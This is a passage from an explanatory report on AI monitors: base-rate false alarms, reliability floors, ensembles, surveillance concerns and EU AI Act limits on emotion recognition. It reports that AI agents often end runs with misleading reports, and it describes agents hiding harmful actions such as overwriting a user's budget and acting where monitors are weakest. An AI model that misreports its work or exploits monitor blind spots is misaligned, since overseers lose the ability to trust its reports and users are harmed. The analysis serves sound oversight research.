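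Rashidi used footage in which running and cycling on a footpath are labeled abnormal. Neither is a crime, and a careful theft may look ordinary.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms when bad acts are rare. Suppose it detects 90% of bad acts and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones, and that one act in 1,000 is bad. Among 100,000 acts, 100 are bad and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 innocent acts. The share of alarms that are real is

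$$\frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%$$

For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the monitor could flag only about one innocent act in 1,100.

In Yagersew's test, 89.5% of the alarms were correct, but half of the clips showed thefts. By the same calculation, if one shopper in 1,000 stole and the model examined everyone, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The simple programs should help by sending the model only the shoppers more likely to be stealing. If one in 50 of those shoppers were stealing, about 14% of alarms would be correct.

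Unlike sabotage, misleading reports by agents aren't rare. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, 55% of runs ended with one. At that rate, about 96% of the alarms from the monitor in the first example would be real. The monitor could therefore be useful for checking agents' reports, even if it is nearly useless for finding a rare act of sabotage.

### Average scores and worst cases

A monitor also has to be right consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and across the variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

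Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly, so it probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. It also uses single questions rather than long recordings, which give a monitor many more chances to make a mistake.

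Kelly and colleagues call a model's consistent performance its reliability floor, as opposed to the ceiling that ordinary benchmarks measure. The floor matters especially for a monitor because one missed act can do serious harm, and because an agent or a thief with something to hide has a reason to act where the monitor is weakest.

This can happen even when nobody is hiding anything. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), a robot failed less often after its control program improved, but a larger share of the remaining failures happened below the rim of a tray, where a fixed camera had a poor view. A monitor's score on the earlier failures would therefore have overstated how well it could detect the later ones.

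The remedy depends on whether the errors are random. A developer could run a monitor three times on each act and raise an alarm if any run flags it. If the errors are independent, this would increase detection from 90% to 99.9%, but also increase false alarms from 5% to 14%. It wouldn't help with events outside the camera's view, because all three runs would miss them. Combining different models helped only slightly in FailBench, where a majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone.

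### The case for the ability and the case for caution

A monitor that could track beliefs and intentions would catch harm that looks ordinary, such as an agent overwriting a user's budget and hiding this behind a true report. It could also raise fewer false alarms by recognizing when a cashier had watched a woman pocket a lipstick and nodded, or when the user had approved the budget change.

When bad acts are rare, reducing false alarms makes the alarms more reliable than catching a few extra bad acts would. In the first example, halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double the share of alarms that are real, from 1.8% to 3.5%, while raising detection from 90% to 100% would increase it only to 2.0%. The same ability would also be useful in an assistant, which could correct a user who still thought the budget was intact before they sent it to anyone.

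The strongest reasons for caution concern the surveillance of people. Yagersew estimates that the system would cost a shop $50 to $100 a month, compared with $200 to $500 for commercial alternatives. At that price, many more shops and employers could have a model judge everyone who passes a camera. Reducing false alarms would mean fewer wrongful accusations, but people would still be watched just as much.

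A model used to monitor people might also infer guilt from how someone looks or behaves. On laboratory videos of people lying, models did little better than guessing, as did people in earlier research. A model could still write a convincing explanation of why someone looked nervous, and a guard might treat that explanation as evidence of guilt.

Cultural differences can add to these errors, because lowering one's eyes before an official can be polite in one place and look evasive in another. The errors could fall mainly on one group and barely show in an average. For example, an overall false-alarm rate of 5% could mean 2% for five-sixths of shoppers and 20% for the rest.

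These objections are weaker when the monitor watches an AI agent, because an agent has no facial expressions to misread and the developer can usually record all of its actions. But an agent's screen may show its user's private messages, and a model that can infer what a user has failed to notice can also infer what its overseers can see.

### The law on inferring emotions and lies

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, bans AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers both selling systems for this purpose and using them. It doesn't apply to monitoring AI agents, because they aren't natural persons.

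Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, noting that someone is smiling is allowed, but concluding that the person is happy counts as emotion recognition, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. The law firm Stevens & Bolton says the ban covers inferring intentions as well as emotions from biometric data. An employer's camera system could therefore be illegal if it inferred from workers' faces that they meant to steal.

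Biometric data here includes facial expressions, voice patterns and the way a person types. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban also protects job applicants and employees on probation. The ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from the content of written text, or detecting physical states such as pain or a pilot's fatigue. It also doesn't stop a call centre from tracking its customers' emotions by voice, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*.

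Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans predicting criminal behaviour solely from profiling or personality traits, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The ban would probably not apply to a monitor that flags a shopper for putting an item under a coat, because the monitor relies on what the shopper did. It might apply to a system that flags people only because they resemble past offenders.

Neither article mentions lie detection. The AI Act lists polygraphs and similar tools for police and border authorities among its high-risk uses, which it regulates but doesn't ban. In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors on employees or applicants. Its definition of "lie detector" includes any similar device used to judge a person's honesty.
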